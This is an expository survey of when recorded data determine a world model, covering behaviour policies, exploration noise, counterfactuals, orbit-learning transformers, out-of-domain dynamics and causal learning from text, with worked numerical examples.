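Many records used to train AI systems include actions, such as a robot's commands or a driver's steering. Each action was an intervention by whoever chose it, but whether the records are enough to determine what actions do depends on the behaviour policy, the rule by which someone chose the actions. Kori and Russo give two conditions for a prediction based on the recorded state and action to also be the effect of setting that action. Nothing unrecorded may have influenced both the action and the outcome, and every action must have had some chance of occurring in every state.

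Skilled operators often violate the condition about unrecorded influences. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) uses the example of a boat pushed by a hidden current, and warns that the condition can fail if the operator perceives more than the record contains. Suppose the current pushes the boat one metre left or right each second, and a skipper who feels it steers one metre the other way. The record then shows a lot of steering and a boat that always goes straight, so a model that fits it perfectly would predict that steering has no effect. If an autopilot that could not sense the current varied its steering at random, the effect would be easy to estimate from the record.

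A lack of variety in the actions causes a different problem, which arises even when the record omits nothing. Suppose a system follows the rule

next state = A × state + B × action + noise,

and the action was always K times the state. Substituting this into the rule gives

next state = (A + BK) × state + noise,

so the record determines only the combination A + BK. If K is 1, a model with A = 0.5 and B = 0.4 has the same combined value, 0.9, as a model with A = 0.8 and B = 0.1. From a state of 10, both predict an average next state of 9.

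If a new controller reverses the action, making it −1 times the state, the two models disagree. From the same state of 10, the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 7, because the multipliers are now 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Any other pair of A and B that adds up to 0.9 fits the record equally well. With A = −1.1 and B = 2, for example, the reversed action multiplies the state by −3.1 at every step, so its magnitude grows without limit. A longer record or random disturbances to the state would not help, because the recorded action would still always equal the state.

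Data from a second operator with different habits could break this tie. If that operator used K = 0.5, the models with B = 0.4 and B = 0.1 would predict multipliers of 0.7 and 0.85 for that part of the record. A record pooled from several operators can therefore rule out more models than a longer record from one, as long as they all controlled the same system and no hidden factor affected who was in charge at any given time.

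Expert demonstrations come close to the single-operator case. In Push-T, a simulated task where an agent must push a block into a target position, experts who are far from the block nearly always move towards it. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) point out that a model trained on such records can fit them while ignoring the action, because the state already indicates what the expert will do. They also note that predictors which agree on every recorded combination of state and action may disagree on new combinations of familiar states and actions.

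### How much exploration breaks the tie

If the operator adds a small random deviation to each action, unlimited data will determine A and B separately, but limited data still leaves different models nearly tied. The predictions of the models with B = 0.4 and B = 0.1 differ by 0.3 times the deviation, or about 0.03 if the deviations are typically 0.1. A new controller whose actions deviate by about 1 would make them differ by 0.3, which is a hundred times the squared error. If the noise in the next state has a standard deviation of 0.4, the gap between the models takes about 700 steps to reach two standard errors when the deviations are 0.1, but only about seven when they are 1.

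Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, prove a general version of this result. They consider actions that combine a fixed response to the state with exploration noise of standard deviation σ. For any small δ, they construct a model whose mean squared error on actions like those recorded is only δ above the minimum. When actions instead vary around the fixed response with a standard deviation of 1, the model's error is δ/σ², which is 100δ when σ = 0.1. They build this model by adding an error to the correct one, proportional to the action's deviation from the fixed response in the direction where the recorded actions vary least. When σ = 0, the altered model fits the record exactly as well as the correct one. Training need not produce the altered model, but a good fit to the record does not rule it out.

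Zhang and colleagues then trained networks on simulated systems with two-dimensional states and actions, using 100,000 transitions per network and six values of σ from 0 to 1. They kept the total spread of the actions constant and varied only the share that the state did not determine. They tested each network on actions like the recorded ones and on actions that were twice as spread out and unrelated to the state. Without exploration noise, the networks predicted the results of the first kind accurately but made large errors on the second and estimated A and B poorly. Both problems lessened as σ increased. The test actions were the same for every σ, so the results support the general trend but not the exact 1/σ² rule.

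These errors also affected planning. A planner used each trained network to choose, from 210 possible action sequences, the one predicted to end nearest a goal. When the data contained little exploration, the chosen sequence could end far from where the network predicted. The average distance from the goal fell almost to zero when the data contained plenty of exploration. Each goal had at least one sequence that reached it exactly, so the remaining distance came from the networks' mistakes.

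### When the coordinates are hidden too

So far the record has contained the state itself. A learner that is given only images must also work out which quantities make up the state, such as the angles of a robot's joints. If the images depend on those quantities in an unknown, nonlinear way, the images alone do not determine them.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, illustrate this with a spiral. They start with a cloud of points whose two coordinates are independent Gaussian variables, so that it looks the same from every direction. They then turn each point around the centre by an angle that grows with its distance, reaching half a turn at a distance of 1 and a full turn at 2. Every point stays at its original distance, so the cloud looks the same as before, but a straight line through the centre becomes a spiral. Someone given the points one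 at a time, in no particular order, could not tell whether they were the original coordinates or the twisted ones.

The order of the frames in a video provides more information. Suppose each true coordinate changes gradually, with a correlation of ρ between one frame and the next. A feature that is a linear function of the coordinates keeps that correlation, while a purely quadratic feature has a correlation of ρ² and a purely cubic one has ρ³. If ρ is 0.9, these correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, so any nonlinear distortion of the coordinates makes the features less correlated from one frame to the next.

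LeJEPA, a method for training networks on images, can take advantage of this. It trains a network to represent successive frames by similar lists of numbers and pushes the overall distribution of those numbers towards a Gaussian. Without the second requirement, the network could represent every frame by the same list. Klindt and colleagues prove that if the true coordinates are Gaussian and change in the way just described, the best solution recovers them up to a rotation or reflection. This ambiguity is usually harmless, like the swapped slots for the red and blue blocks. A planner would choose the same actions either way if its objective does not depend on the orientation of the axes, as when it minimises distance to a goal.

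The result depends heavily on the Gaussian assumption. Klindt and colleagues prove that, among worlds whose coordinates are independent and have stable statistics and additive noise, the method can guarantee linear recovery only if the coordinates are Gaussian. They accept that whether real-world coordinates are Gaussian is "unknowable from observations alone", though they argue that quantities that sum many small influences tend to be roughly Gaussian. They also prove that the recovered coordinates are nearly right if training comes close to its optimum without reaching it.

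To see what happens outside these conditions, they trained networks on images of a simulated arm with two joints. For one dataset, they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian random process. The other came from 10,000 episodes in which a trained agent moved the arm towards goals. A linear function of the true angles could explain 95% of the variation in the learned representation for the Gaussian data when successive frames were very similar, but never more than 50% for the goal-directed data. The reverse fit was better. With frames eight steps apart, a linear function of the representation learned from the goal-directed data explained almost 80% of the variation in each angle.

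Klindt and colleagues conclude that data from exploration resembling a random walk would be better for training. Their experiment only partly supports this. They drew the angles for the Gaussian dataset directly, so no agent had to explore, and a real robot might have trouble moving that way. The goal-directed data also broke several of the theorem's assumptions at once. The angles were not Gaussian, one joint changed faster than the other, and the angles wrapped around at their limits, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these violations.

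The theorem covers frames without actions. Zhang and colleagues extend it to systems with actions, and prove that the best solution recovers both the state and the effects of the actions, up to a rotation or reflection, if two conditions hold:

- Action variation: once the state is known, the actions still vary in every direction.
- Predictability: every direction of the true state is easier to predict than any nonlinear feature.

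The previous state and action predict some share of the variance along each principal direction of the state. The predictability condition requires the smallest share to exceed the square of the largest. Shares of 0.6 and 0.5 meet this condition, since 0.6² is 0.36. If the shares are 0.6 and 0.3, the condition fails, and a curved function of the first coordinate might be easier to predict than the second coordinate. The network might then represent that function instead.

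Zhang and colleagues tested the predictability condition with four distortions between the state and the observation. They kept the larger share at 0.6 and raised the other from 0.1 to 0.6. Errors fell steadily, with no sudden change at 0.36, so recovery does not necessarily fail when the condition is not met.

The theorem applies only to systems with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, where each observation contains the whole state. A single photograph of a moving object does not contain the whole state, because it omits the object's speed. The proof also assumes unlimited data and covers only the average next state. A robot that makes and breaks contact with objects does not have linear dynamics, so the theorem does not guarantee that a model of it trained on varied actions would be right.

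### What would have happened in the same current

A model that correctly predicts how often each outcome follows each action may still not determine what would have happened on a particular occasion under a different action. After a boat has drifted off course, for example, its owner may want to know where another heading would have taken it in the same current. A record of single journeys never contains two headings under the same current, and *Counterfactual World Models* proves that no model can answer the owner's question from such a record without further assumptions.

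Suppose the boat is equally likely to land anywhere along a one-kilometre shore, whichever of two headings it takes. If currents carry it to 0.9 km on the first heading, the same currents might have carried it to 0.9 km on the second in one possible world, but to 0.1 km in another where the effect is reversed. Both worlds give the same distribution of landing places for each heading, so no number of journeys could distinguish them, even if the headings were chosen at random.

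For many physical systems, a plausible assumption lets us estimate what would have happened under a different action. If the boat's motor and the current act as separate forces, the current shifts the boat by about the same amount on either heading over a short time. To get the outcome for the other heading, we add the predicted difference between the two headings to the observed outcome. Suppose the model predicts an average position of 10 metres east on the actual heading and 4 metres east on the alternative. If the boat ended up 13 metres east, the current apparently added 3 metres, so the alternative would have taken it to 7 metres east.

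In four simulated systems, the predictions explained 38–46% of the variation in the true alternative outcomes before this correction and 86–96% after it, without retraining the models. For a simulated underwater vehicle, the corrected predictions explained 90–94%, but only with sixteen times as much data. The correction works best over short steps. When the steps are already short, halving them reduces the unexplained share of the disturbance's effect to about a quarter of its previous value.

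The correction fails when the disturbance changes the strength of the action. Suppose a motor delivers 80% of its commanded push on average, but wear has reduced it to 60% today. A command of 10 then moves the boat 6 metres instead of the predicted 8. For a command of 20, the correction subtracts the same 2 metres from the predicted 16 and gives 14, but the boat would move 12. We can sometimes detect this kind of failure from a record, because the outcomes of larger commands are more spread out, but we cannot confirm from a record that the correction is safe. In the shoreline example, the spread is the same for both headings, yet in the world where the currents have reverse effects, the correction's mean squared error is four times that of guessing the middle of the shore.

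### Was it the plan or the model?

A similar ambiguity arises when an agent uses a world model to choose its actions and does badly. The world model may have been wrong, or the agent may have planned badly with the model it had. In *Dual-Frontier*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) define the agent's share of the loss as the part that would remain if the same planner had a perfect world model, and attribute the rest to errors in the actual model. They prove that watching the agent for any length of time may reveal nothing about how the loss divides between the two.

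Their proof uses a task with three actions. Suppose success is worth 10 points.

- The first action always fails.
- The second succeeds with some unknown probability.
- The third always succeeds.

The agent's world model wrongly predicts that all three actions fail. Its planner compares only the first two and chooses the first when they seem equally good. The agent therefore always takes the first action and scores zero, as its model predicted.

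If the second action always succeeds, a correct model would have led the planner to take it and score 10, so the model caused the whole loss. If the second action always fails, even a perfect model would have left the score at zero, so the planner caused the whole loss by never considering the third action. Success probabilities in between split the loss between the model and the planner in every possible proportion. The agent never tries the second action, so its record is the same in all these cases, and knowing exactly how the planner and the world model work does not help. Any method of estimating the planner's share from this record will have an average error of at least 5 points in some version of the task, and no method can tell the two extreme cases apart better than chance.

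The world model made no errors about the action the agent took, so checking its past predictions would have revealed no problem. Zhu and colleagues show that the missing information concerns the untried action. In 400 pairs of simulated worlds with identical records, evidence about the action that differed between them raised accuracy in assigning blame from about 50% to 100%. In the three-action task, one trial of the second action would not always be enough, because an action that succeeds half the time may fail on the first attempt. Repeated trials would determine its success probability as precisely as needed.

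## What neural networks learn from recorded trajectories

Even when many models fit a record, training a neural network produces only one. Which one depends on the network's design and the training procedure. Researchers have studied this dependence most closely with planetary orbits, because the correct law is known.

A recording of a single orbit can fit more than one force law. In *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, Yuan and Liu (2026) consider an object that circles a fixed centre at a distance of 1 and a speed of 1. If the pull towards the centre has a strength of 1 at that distance, the object stays on the circle whether the pull weakens with the square of the distance, like gravity, or grows in proportion to distance, like a spring's. The two laws give the same position at every moment, so a recording of any length fits both exactly.

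The laws predict different motion if someone releases the object from rest at a distance of 2, where gravity accelerates it at 0.25 and the spring at 2. After 0.4 units of time, it is 1.98 from the centre under gravity and 1.84 under the spring. If each measurement has a typical error of 0.1, we would pick the wrong law about a quarter of the time from one release, and about 2% of the time from the average of nine.

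A record of many elongated orbits is more informative, because each planet's distance from the sun varies. Gravity puts the sun at one focus of each ellipse, whereas a spring-like pull would put it at the centre, so the record rules out a spring-like pull. A network trained on the record still might not learn gravity.

### Ten million solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets that did not pull on one another. Each system was recorded as a list of planet positions at intervals of either a week or six months. The team divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network predicted a position by choosing a bin for each coordinate, much as a language model chooses the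 next word.

The network predicted orbits in new solar systems with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planets don't move.

Vafa and colleagues developed a test called an inductive bias probe to find out what else the network had learned. It is based on the idea that the way a learner extends a few examples to new cases reveals its assumptions.

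1. Choose the state that the network is supposed to have learned, such as the masses, relative positions and relative velocities in a solar system.
2. Make up a small dataset in which each label depends only on that state.
3. Train a copy of the network a little further on this dataset, which is called fine-tuning, and collect its predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat this with many made-up datasets. Check whether inputs with the same state tend to get the same prediction, and inputs with different states different ones.

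In a simple case, a counter starts on the first of five squares in a row. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both leave it on the second square. If a network extrapolates from the counter's position, it should give both sequences the same label, whatever the made-up labels are. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer scored 0.48 for treating sequences that end on the same square alike and 0.68 for distinguishing those that end on different squares. Yet the next move it rated most likely was always legal. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates an internal memory at each step, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same two measures.

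For the orbits, the team fine-tuned the transformer on 100 datasets of 100 examples each and compared it with an "oracle", a simple model given the true state directly. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the gravitational force on a planet. It did poorly even on our solar system, where they gave it the true force at 1% of the recorded points. They then used about 10,000 simulated systems and ran a program that searches for a short formula to fit the network's predictions. The correct formula is m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. On five random samples of systems, the program returned five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. The same program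 found the correct law all five times when they applied it to an oracle that averaged the forces in the two most similar known states.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it used a different law for each sample. But all five formulas describe the same fine-tuned network, so they are better evidence that no short formula fits the network's predictions than that the network contains five laws.

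Part of the difficulty comes from the data. A planet's acceleration depends on the sun's mass but hardly at all on the planet's own mass, so a light planet and a heavy one can follow practically the same orbit. The force on the heavy planet is greater, but no network could infer that from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by revealing the force at two points in every test system, so the network had to infer only the effect of distance.

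A second transformer, trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, did no better on the probe, and the formula search returned m₁/eʳ. In such pairs, the relative sizes of the two orbits depend on the ratio of the masses, so the failure cannot be due entirely to the data leaving planetary mass undetermined.

### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network, including a transformer, on 20 million games of Othello, each written as a list of moves. The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. But after fine-tuning for the probe, it scored only 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer not pretrained on any games scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning, so training on the games had made the network worse at telling different boards apart.

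The boards the network confused tended to have the same legal moves. Its score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when they allowed the same moves and 0.63 when they did not, and all five types of network showed a gap of this kind. Networks fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often produced one with some wrong pieces but exactly the right set of legal moves.

Two boards with the same legal moves now can have different legal moves a few turns later, so a long record of games distinguishes them. Ambiguity in the data therefore does not explain this failure. A network that kept no information about the difference would eventually predict illegal moves, but these networks rarely did. The probe seems to show which features a network relies on when it has only 100 examples, rather than everything it has stored.

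With more examples, training on the games did help. Vafa and colleagues tested networks on predicting which colour had more pieces on the board, and the transformer trained on games was right 96% of the time, against 75% for the untrained one. Networks with better probe scores generally did better on such tasks, though the correlation with accuracy ranged from 0.48 to 0.96 across tasks.

### The same orbits and two kinds of model

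Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit experiment failed because of how Vafa and colleagues designed the network. The first problem they identify is that the network represents each of the 7,000 bins by a list of numbers that starts out random, so training has to discover which bins are close together. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear function of these lists explained only 86% of the variation in the true coordinates. Errors in position also lead to errors in the distance that gravity depends on.

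In tests on simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that the unexplained share grew as the number of bins to the power 1.33 and shrank as the amount of data to the power 1.15. With twice as many bins, the model therefore needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

The network next received continuous coordinates instead of bins. Small errors then built up from one prediction to the next, and in the forecasts the planet often fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to correct such errors. With this change, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than bins for every amount of data tested.

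Even so, gravity did not emerge clearly until they also shortened the context, the number of past positions that the network can use. Newton's laws need only two. Over a short interval Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the effect of gravity. On a circular orbit with a radius and speed of 1 and an interval of 0.2, the planet ends up 0.04 closer to the sun than the straight line would take it. The force at the current position determines this correction, and a network that receives only two positions has to supply it.

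A network given 100 past positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along the curve, because planets move in ellipses, as Kepler found. To see which method each network used, Liu and colleagues tried to predict the force and the ellipse's dimensions from that network's internal activity, using linear functions.

| | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² for the force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
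| R² for the ellipse's dimensions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Forecasts | less accurate | more accurate |

The orbits were the same in both cases, so the context length determined which kind of model the network learned. The more Kepler-like model also predicted better, probably because many noisy points constrain a curve more tightly than two do. Extending a straight line through two positions with independent errors multiplies the error by about 2.2. Someone who chose between the networks by their predictions would therefore pick the one that represents the force less accurately.

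The choice should matter if something, such as a rocket, changes a planet's course. The force would still depend on position in the same way, but the earlier points would lie on the planet's old ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would handle unfamiliar situations better, but they did not test this.

Liu and colleagues' solution also depends on a simpler dataset. All their planets orbit a star of the same mass, whereas the stars in Vafa and colleagues' simulations ranged from 0.5 to 5 times the sun's mass. When the mass varies, two positions are not enough to determine the next one, because a third is needed to measure how sharply the path bends and so how heavy the star is. Liu and colleagues chose a context of exactly two because they knew the form of Newton's equation, though they describe the short context as a minimal assumption.

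Other researchers have built more of the physics into the network. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026), a review, reports that the law of gravity can be recovered from orbits if the network represents bodies and the forces between pairs of them. It adds that assumed physics helps the network extrapolate when the assumptions are correct, but can hide a new effect if imposed too rigidly.

### Information that a network contains but does not use

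Liu and colleagues' evidence comes from linear probes, which test whether a linear function of a network's internal activity can reproduce some quantity. They acknowledge that a researcher has to know which quantity to look for, and that a successful probe does not yield an equation. A network can also contain a quantity without using it.

In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained a small network to predict the next position and velocity of a swinging pendulum. A linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy from the network's activity with an R² of 1.00. They then replaced the part of the activity that encoded energy with the value from a different swing. If the network had been using the energy, its prediction should have shifted accordingly, but the correlation between the two changes was −0.01. The network didn't need the energy because position and velocity are enough to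 predict the next moment.

The distinction can matter when conditions change. Liao and Cao tested twelve networks on a task that could be solved either by using the relevant quantity or by a shortcut that worked only in the training data. All twelve got a perfect score on the probe. In new conditions, the six that relied on the shortcut were right about 14% of the time, while the other six were always right. The replacement test predicted accuracy in the new conditions with a correlation of 0.97. Because the networks fell into two such distinct groups, that correlation is weak evidence of how well the test would rank networks that differ less. The task was also artificial and designed to offer a shortcut.

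Liu and colleagues did not report a test of this kind, so their probes don't show whether the short-context network uses the force it encodes. There is still a fairly strong case that it does, because a network given two positions needs the force, or something equivalent, to predict the third.

A similar caution applies to *JEPA-Anything* (2026), which reports that a network trained on simulated orbits recovered one of Kepler's laws. Under that law, an orbit's frequency is proportional to its size to the power −1.5, and the frequencies in the network's internal activity gave a power of −1.4991. This rules out a spring-like pull, under which orbits of every size would take the same time. But any network that forecasts orbits well has to get their timing right, so the result doesn't show whether this one calculates forces or continues ellipses.

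### A valley that the record never visited

With orbits, the data contained more than the network used. In other cases the record has a gap, and the network has to fill it somehow. A standard example is the Duffing system, which behaves like a ball rolling with friction over a landscape with two valleys. In one version, the ball's acceleration is

x − x³/10 − v/2,

where x is its position and v its velocity. It can come to rest at the bottom of either valley, where x is 3.16 or −3.16. The starting positions and velocities that lead to one resting place form its *basin of attraction*.

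Suppose a ball can settle in either of two valleys, and every recorded ball ends up in the left one. The states from which a ball ends up in a valley form that valley's basin. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) prove in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* that infinitely many smooth models then fit the left basin perfectly but are wrong about the right basin by at least some fixed amount. This happens because a ball never leaves its basin, so changing the law of motion in the right basin doesn't change any recorded path.

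Three types of model, each trained 50 times on four trajectories from one basin, reproduced that basin but generally failed on the other. More data from the first basin did not help. The same types of model learned both basins when trained on data from both, so the earlier failures came from the lack of data on the second basin, not from insufficient capacity.

Göring and colleagues took 20 networks that already described both basins correctly and trained them further on data from only one. The error in that basin hardly changed, but the error in the other rose about twentyfold. Nothing in the training data penalised the networks for losing the second basin. The team also found that networks with the usual random starting values have only one stable state before training, which biases them towards the wrong answer here.

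With a strong enough assumption, data from one valley can also determine the law in the other. A method called SINDy builds the law from a list of possible terms that the user supplies. If the list includes x, x³ and v, a single trajectory from the left valley is normally enough to determine their coefficients, and the same coefficients apply in the right valley. If x³ is missing, the law is accurate at best near the data.

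Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025) found in *Learning Beyond Experience* that a network can sometimes succeed without such a list. They used a reservoir computer, a random network whose internal connections stay fixed while training adjusts only the final layer. After training on ten trajectories that all ended in the left valley, the network correctly predicted a second resting place on the right. It needed only ten observations of a new trajectory to start each forecast.

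This is consistent with the theorem, which shows that wrong models fit the data but not that every training method will produce one. The reservoir computer's inductive bias happened to suit the system. The record may also have held more information than "one basin" suggests, because a fast ball can cross the right valley before it settles in the left. Its path reveals the slope of the ground there if we assume that the slope does not depend on speed. Göring and colleagues' theorem allows models in which the slope does depend on speed.

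### Past a tipping point

A related problem arises when an outside condition moves beyond its recorded range. In the Lorenz system, a simplified model of air circulation, raising the parameter ρ past about 24.74 turns steady flow into chaos. *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Trede, Doll and colleagues, 2026) trained networks only on values of ρ that gave steady flow, then tested their predictions at higher values.

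A standard network matched the system within the training range but failed at the transition. Trede and colleagues attribute this failure to effects of ρ that the data do not determine. The system has three variables, and each can influence its own rate of change and those of the other two. That makes nine possible influences. In the true system ρ alters only one of them, but a flexible network can let ρ alter all nine. The extra effects may be too small to notice within the training range, but they grow in proportion to the distance beyond it.

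The team therefore added a penalty that favours networks in which ρ affects few things. Networks trained with and without the penalty fitted the recorded conditions about equally well, but those trained with it also reproduced the chaotic flow far beyond the transition.

For another system, a model of a chemical reaction that can start to oscillate, the networks were altered so that one number controlled where the steady state lies and another controlled how quickly the system returns to it. In real systems these two properties often change at different rates, but a single number forces them to change together. The altered networks correctly predicted both the start of the oscillations and the return to a steady state at still higher settings. Giving the standard network a second number without separating the two numbers' roles did not have this effect.

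Both changes rely on assumptions about the system being modelled. Trede and colleagues assume that an outside condition enters the equations in a simple way, and the penalty works only if that condition affects few of the equations. They acknowledge that some systems may not satisfy these assumptions. A modeller with data only from before the transition cannot confirm that a particular system does.

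### Storms, rivers and genes

Tests with real measurements show the same mixture of causes. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed all the strong tropical cyclones (Categories 3 to 5) from the training data of a weather model called FourCastNet. The resulting model could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms, and its overall accuracy did not reveal this, because it forecast global weather about as well as a model trained on all the data. When the team removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model had some skill at forecasting them there. It could generalise from strong storms in other basins, but not from weaker storms to stronger ones.

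Predictions of river flow in a warmer climate are harder to test because nobody has measured those flows yet. In *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections under climate change*, Wi and Steinschneider (2024) trained an LSTM on 212 catchments around the Great Lakes. It reproduced past flows much better than three conventional catchment models. Wi and Steinschneider then raised the temperature in all the models and left the rainfall unchanged. When evaporation was estimated from the available energy, the conventional models typically predicted 6% to 9% less flow, while the LSTM predicted 20% less.

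A likely reason is that warm days in the record also tend to be sunny. A network can therefore fit the past flows almost as well by linking evaporation to temperature, even when much of it is due to sunlight. Warming the air without adding sunlight separates the two effects. When Wi and Steinschneider used a network that had to conserve water and limit its losses to the evaporation that the available energy allowed, its response resembled that of the conventional models. This agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't replace a measurement, because the conventional models could share an error.

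In gene experiments, researchers can check a network's predictions directly. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested how well seven neural networks predict the change in a cell's gene activity when an experimenter switches on two genes together. Five of the networks were large models pretrained on data from many cells. All seven could learn from 100 experiments on single genes and 62 on pairs, and were tested on another 62 pairs. They all did worse than adding up the effects of the two genes measured separately.

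Underdetermination cannot explain this result, because simply adding the effects measured in the same single-gene experiments gave better predictions than the networks did. The data may well leave open how particular genes interact, but they supported more accurate predictions than the networks made.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

Robot training data often contain every position and every action that a new task needs, but rarely in the combinations it needs, as in the block-pushing records in the previous section. To measure how well world models work on new combinations, Nam and colleagues built eight new tasks from four existing ones. In one, the agent has to avoid the block instead of pushing it. They checked that the positions and actions in each new task were individually familiar from the training data, so mainly the combinations were new.

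World models of several designs, trained only on the original tasks, did worse on the new ones. Nam and colleagues also trained models that received the true positions of the objects. Their predictions and plans got worse too, so poor vision was not the only cause. These results don't establish whether the data or the training caused the decline, because the new combinations were rare in the expert data but not absent, and another network might have learned more from the same few examples.

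*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) separates these causes more sharply by testing models trained to predict videos of pendulums that hang from a shaking support. For small swings, the force that pulls a pendulum back is nearly proportional to its angle. For larger swings, it is slightly weaker than a proportional force would be, by a fraction of about θ²/6 at an angle of θ radians, or 0.7% at 0.2 radians. A model learned nonlinear effects without any physics built into its training, even though they accounted for only 0.74% of the squared displacement in the training videos.

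The same model could not continue a swing correctly from a single frame. One frame does not show the pendulum's velocity, so better training could at most have produced a good guess. Models could also fail to carry the motion over from one stretch of video to the next. This second failure comes from the network, because the earlier frames show the velocity.

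## What text adds to raw measurements

The networks in the previous section learned from recorded positions, board moves and weather. Language models learn from text, which unlike those records includes people's accounts of what happened when they intervened in the world.

### The argument from passive training

Some researchers argue that a language model can know only correlations. Their first premise, which the causal hierarchy theorem implies, is that passive observations alone cannot, in general, determine the effects of interventions. Their second is that a language model's training data are passive observations, because the model only reads text that other people wrote. Pearl reached the same conclusion in 2018 about any system that merely optimises some property of its data.

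The second premise conflates two meanings of "passive". Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that experimental results are still experimental for someone who only reads about them. The theorem concerns how the recorded values arose, not how the record reached the learner. If a chemist chose the temperature of a reaction at random, anyone who reads the results has evidence about the effect of temperature.

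People also write down causes and laws, which a table of measurements doesn't contain. A recording of one circular orbit fits both gravity and a spring-like pull, but the sentence "the pull weakens with the square of the distance" rules out the spring-like pull.

Critics reply that language models are "causal parrots", which repeat causal facts from their training text and cannot be expected to generalise. Repetition is still useful when someone has already run the relevant experiment, because a correctly repeated result provides the information needed to choose between world models that fit the recorded data equally well. It won't help with a system that nobody has described.

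### One sentence and a million rows

Suppose a table records whether each of a million adults took a daily supplement and whether they had a heart attack in the next five years.

| | People | Heart attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Took the supplement | 200,000 | 4,000 (2%) |
| Did not take it | 800,000 | 32,000 (4%) |

In one model, the supplement halves everyone's risk of a heart attack, from 4% to 2%. In another, it does nothing, but people who look after their health have a risk of 1% and everyone else has a risk of 5%. Nobody recorded who belongs to which group. If three-quarters of the people who take the supplement look after their health, their average risk is 2%. If a quarter of the people who don't take it look after their health, their average risk is 4%. Both models fit the table exactly, and more rows of the same kind would not show which is right. If everyone took the supplement, the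 first model predicts that 2% would have heart attacks and the second predicts 3.6%.

The record might also include this sentence: "Researchers assigned 20,000 adults at random to the supplement or a dummy pill, and within five years 360 of the 10,000 on the supplement and 362 of the 10,000 on the dummy pill had heart attacks." If the supplement halved the risk, there should have been about 200 heart attacks in the supplement group and 400 in the dummy-pill group. The reported figures are more than 10²³ times as likely if the supplement does nothing as they are if it halves the risk.

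However, the sentence's value as evidence depends on how reliable the report is. If there is a 1% chance that someone invented the figures to look like a trial of a useless supplement, the sentence favours the second model by a factor of only about 100. Text therefore replaces the assumption that no hidden cause links the supplement to heart attacks with the assumption that the researchers ran the trial properly and reported it honestly. The new assumption is usually easier to check, because other people can repeat the trial.

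### Learning how to experiment

A reported result settles a question about the system it describes. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a passive learner could also learn a method for investigating new systems.

Each task had five variables, A to E, and the causal links between them changed from task to task. An expert program set each variable in turn and observed how the others responded. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. A network learned to imitate recordings of this expert without taking any actions during training. The recordings covered 1,277 arrangements of causal links. D did not affect E in any of them, even indirectly, although a common cause could make the two correlated.

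In the test, D did affect E, and the network could make five interventions of its own before it received the goal. It came close to the best possible score, even when the best way to raise E was to set D. Its choices matched the expert's more often than those of four simpler strategies, two of which relied on correlations. The recordings could not have taught the network that D affects E in the new tasks, so it must have used the results of its interventions.

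Networks that could only watch the new systems, and not intervene in them, did much worse. The networks also generalised less well when the recordings were less varied, with 428 arrangements of causal links instead of 1,277, and they did poorly with 195.

In another of the team's experiments, written explanations influenced which rule networks learned when three rules fitted the rewards equally well. In the training tasks, the rewarded object was the odd one out in colour, shape and texture at once. The networks learned to predict a written explanation as well as to imitate the expert. In later tests, each object was unusual in only one way. Networks trained with explanations about shape tended to choose the object with the odd shape, while those trained with explanations about texture tended to choose the one with the odd texture.

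Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. They gave it four worked examples of a similar game, in which the rewarded feature was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could then experiment to find the rewarded feature in a new game where a third feature earned the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The team had used practice games to choose the best of ten sets of examples, so this tested what the model could do with good guidance.

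All these systems were small and had no feedback loops, and the networks' training data included an expert's experiments. The results disprove the general claim that passive training cannot teach a learner to find causes. They don't show how well the method would work in a laboratory, where someone first has to decide which variables to consider.

### Familiar causes and unfamiliar ones

A language model can learn that altitude affects temperature because many people have written about it. *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models* (2026) notes that most attempts to find causes with language models rely on variable names to elicit this kind of knowledge. Its method removes all meaning from the events, so the model can use only the pattern of the sequence.

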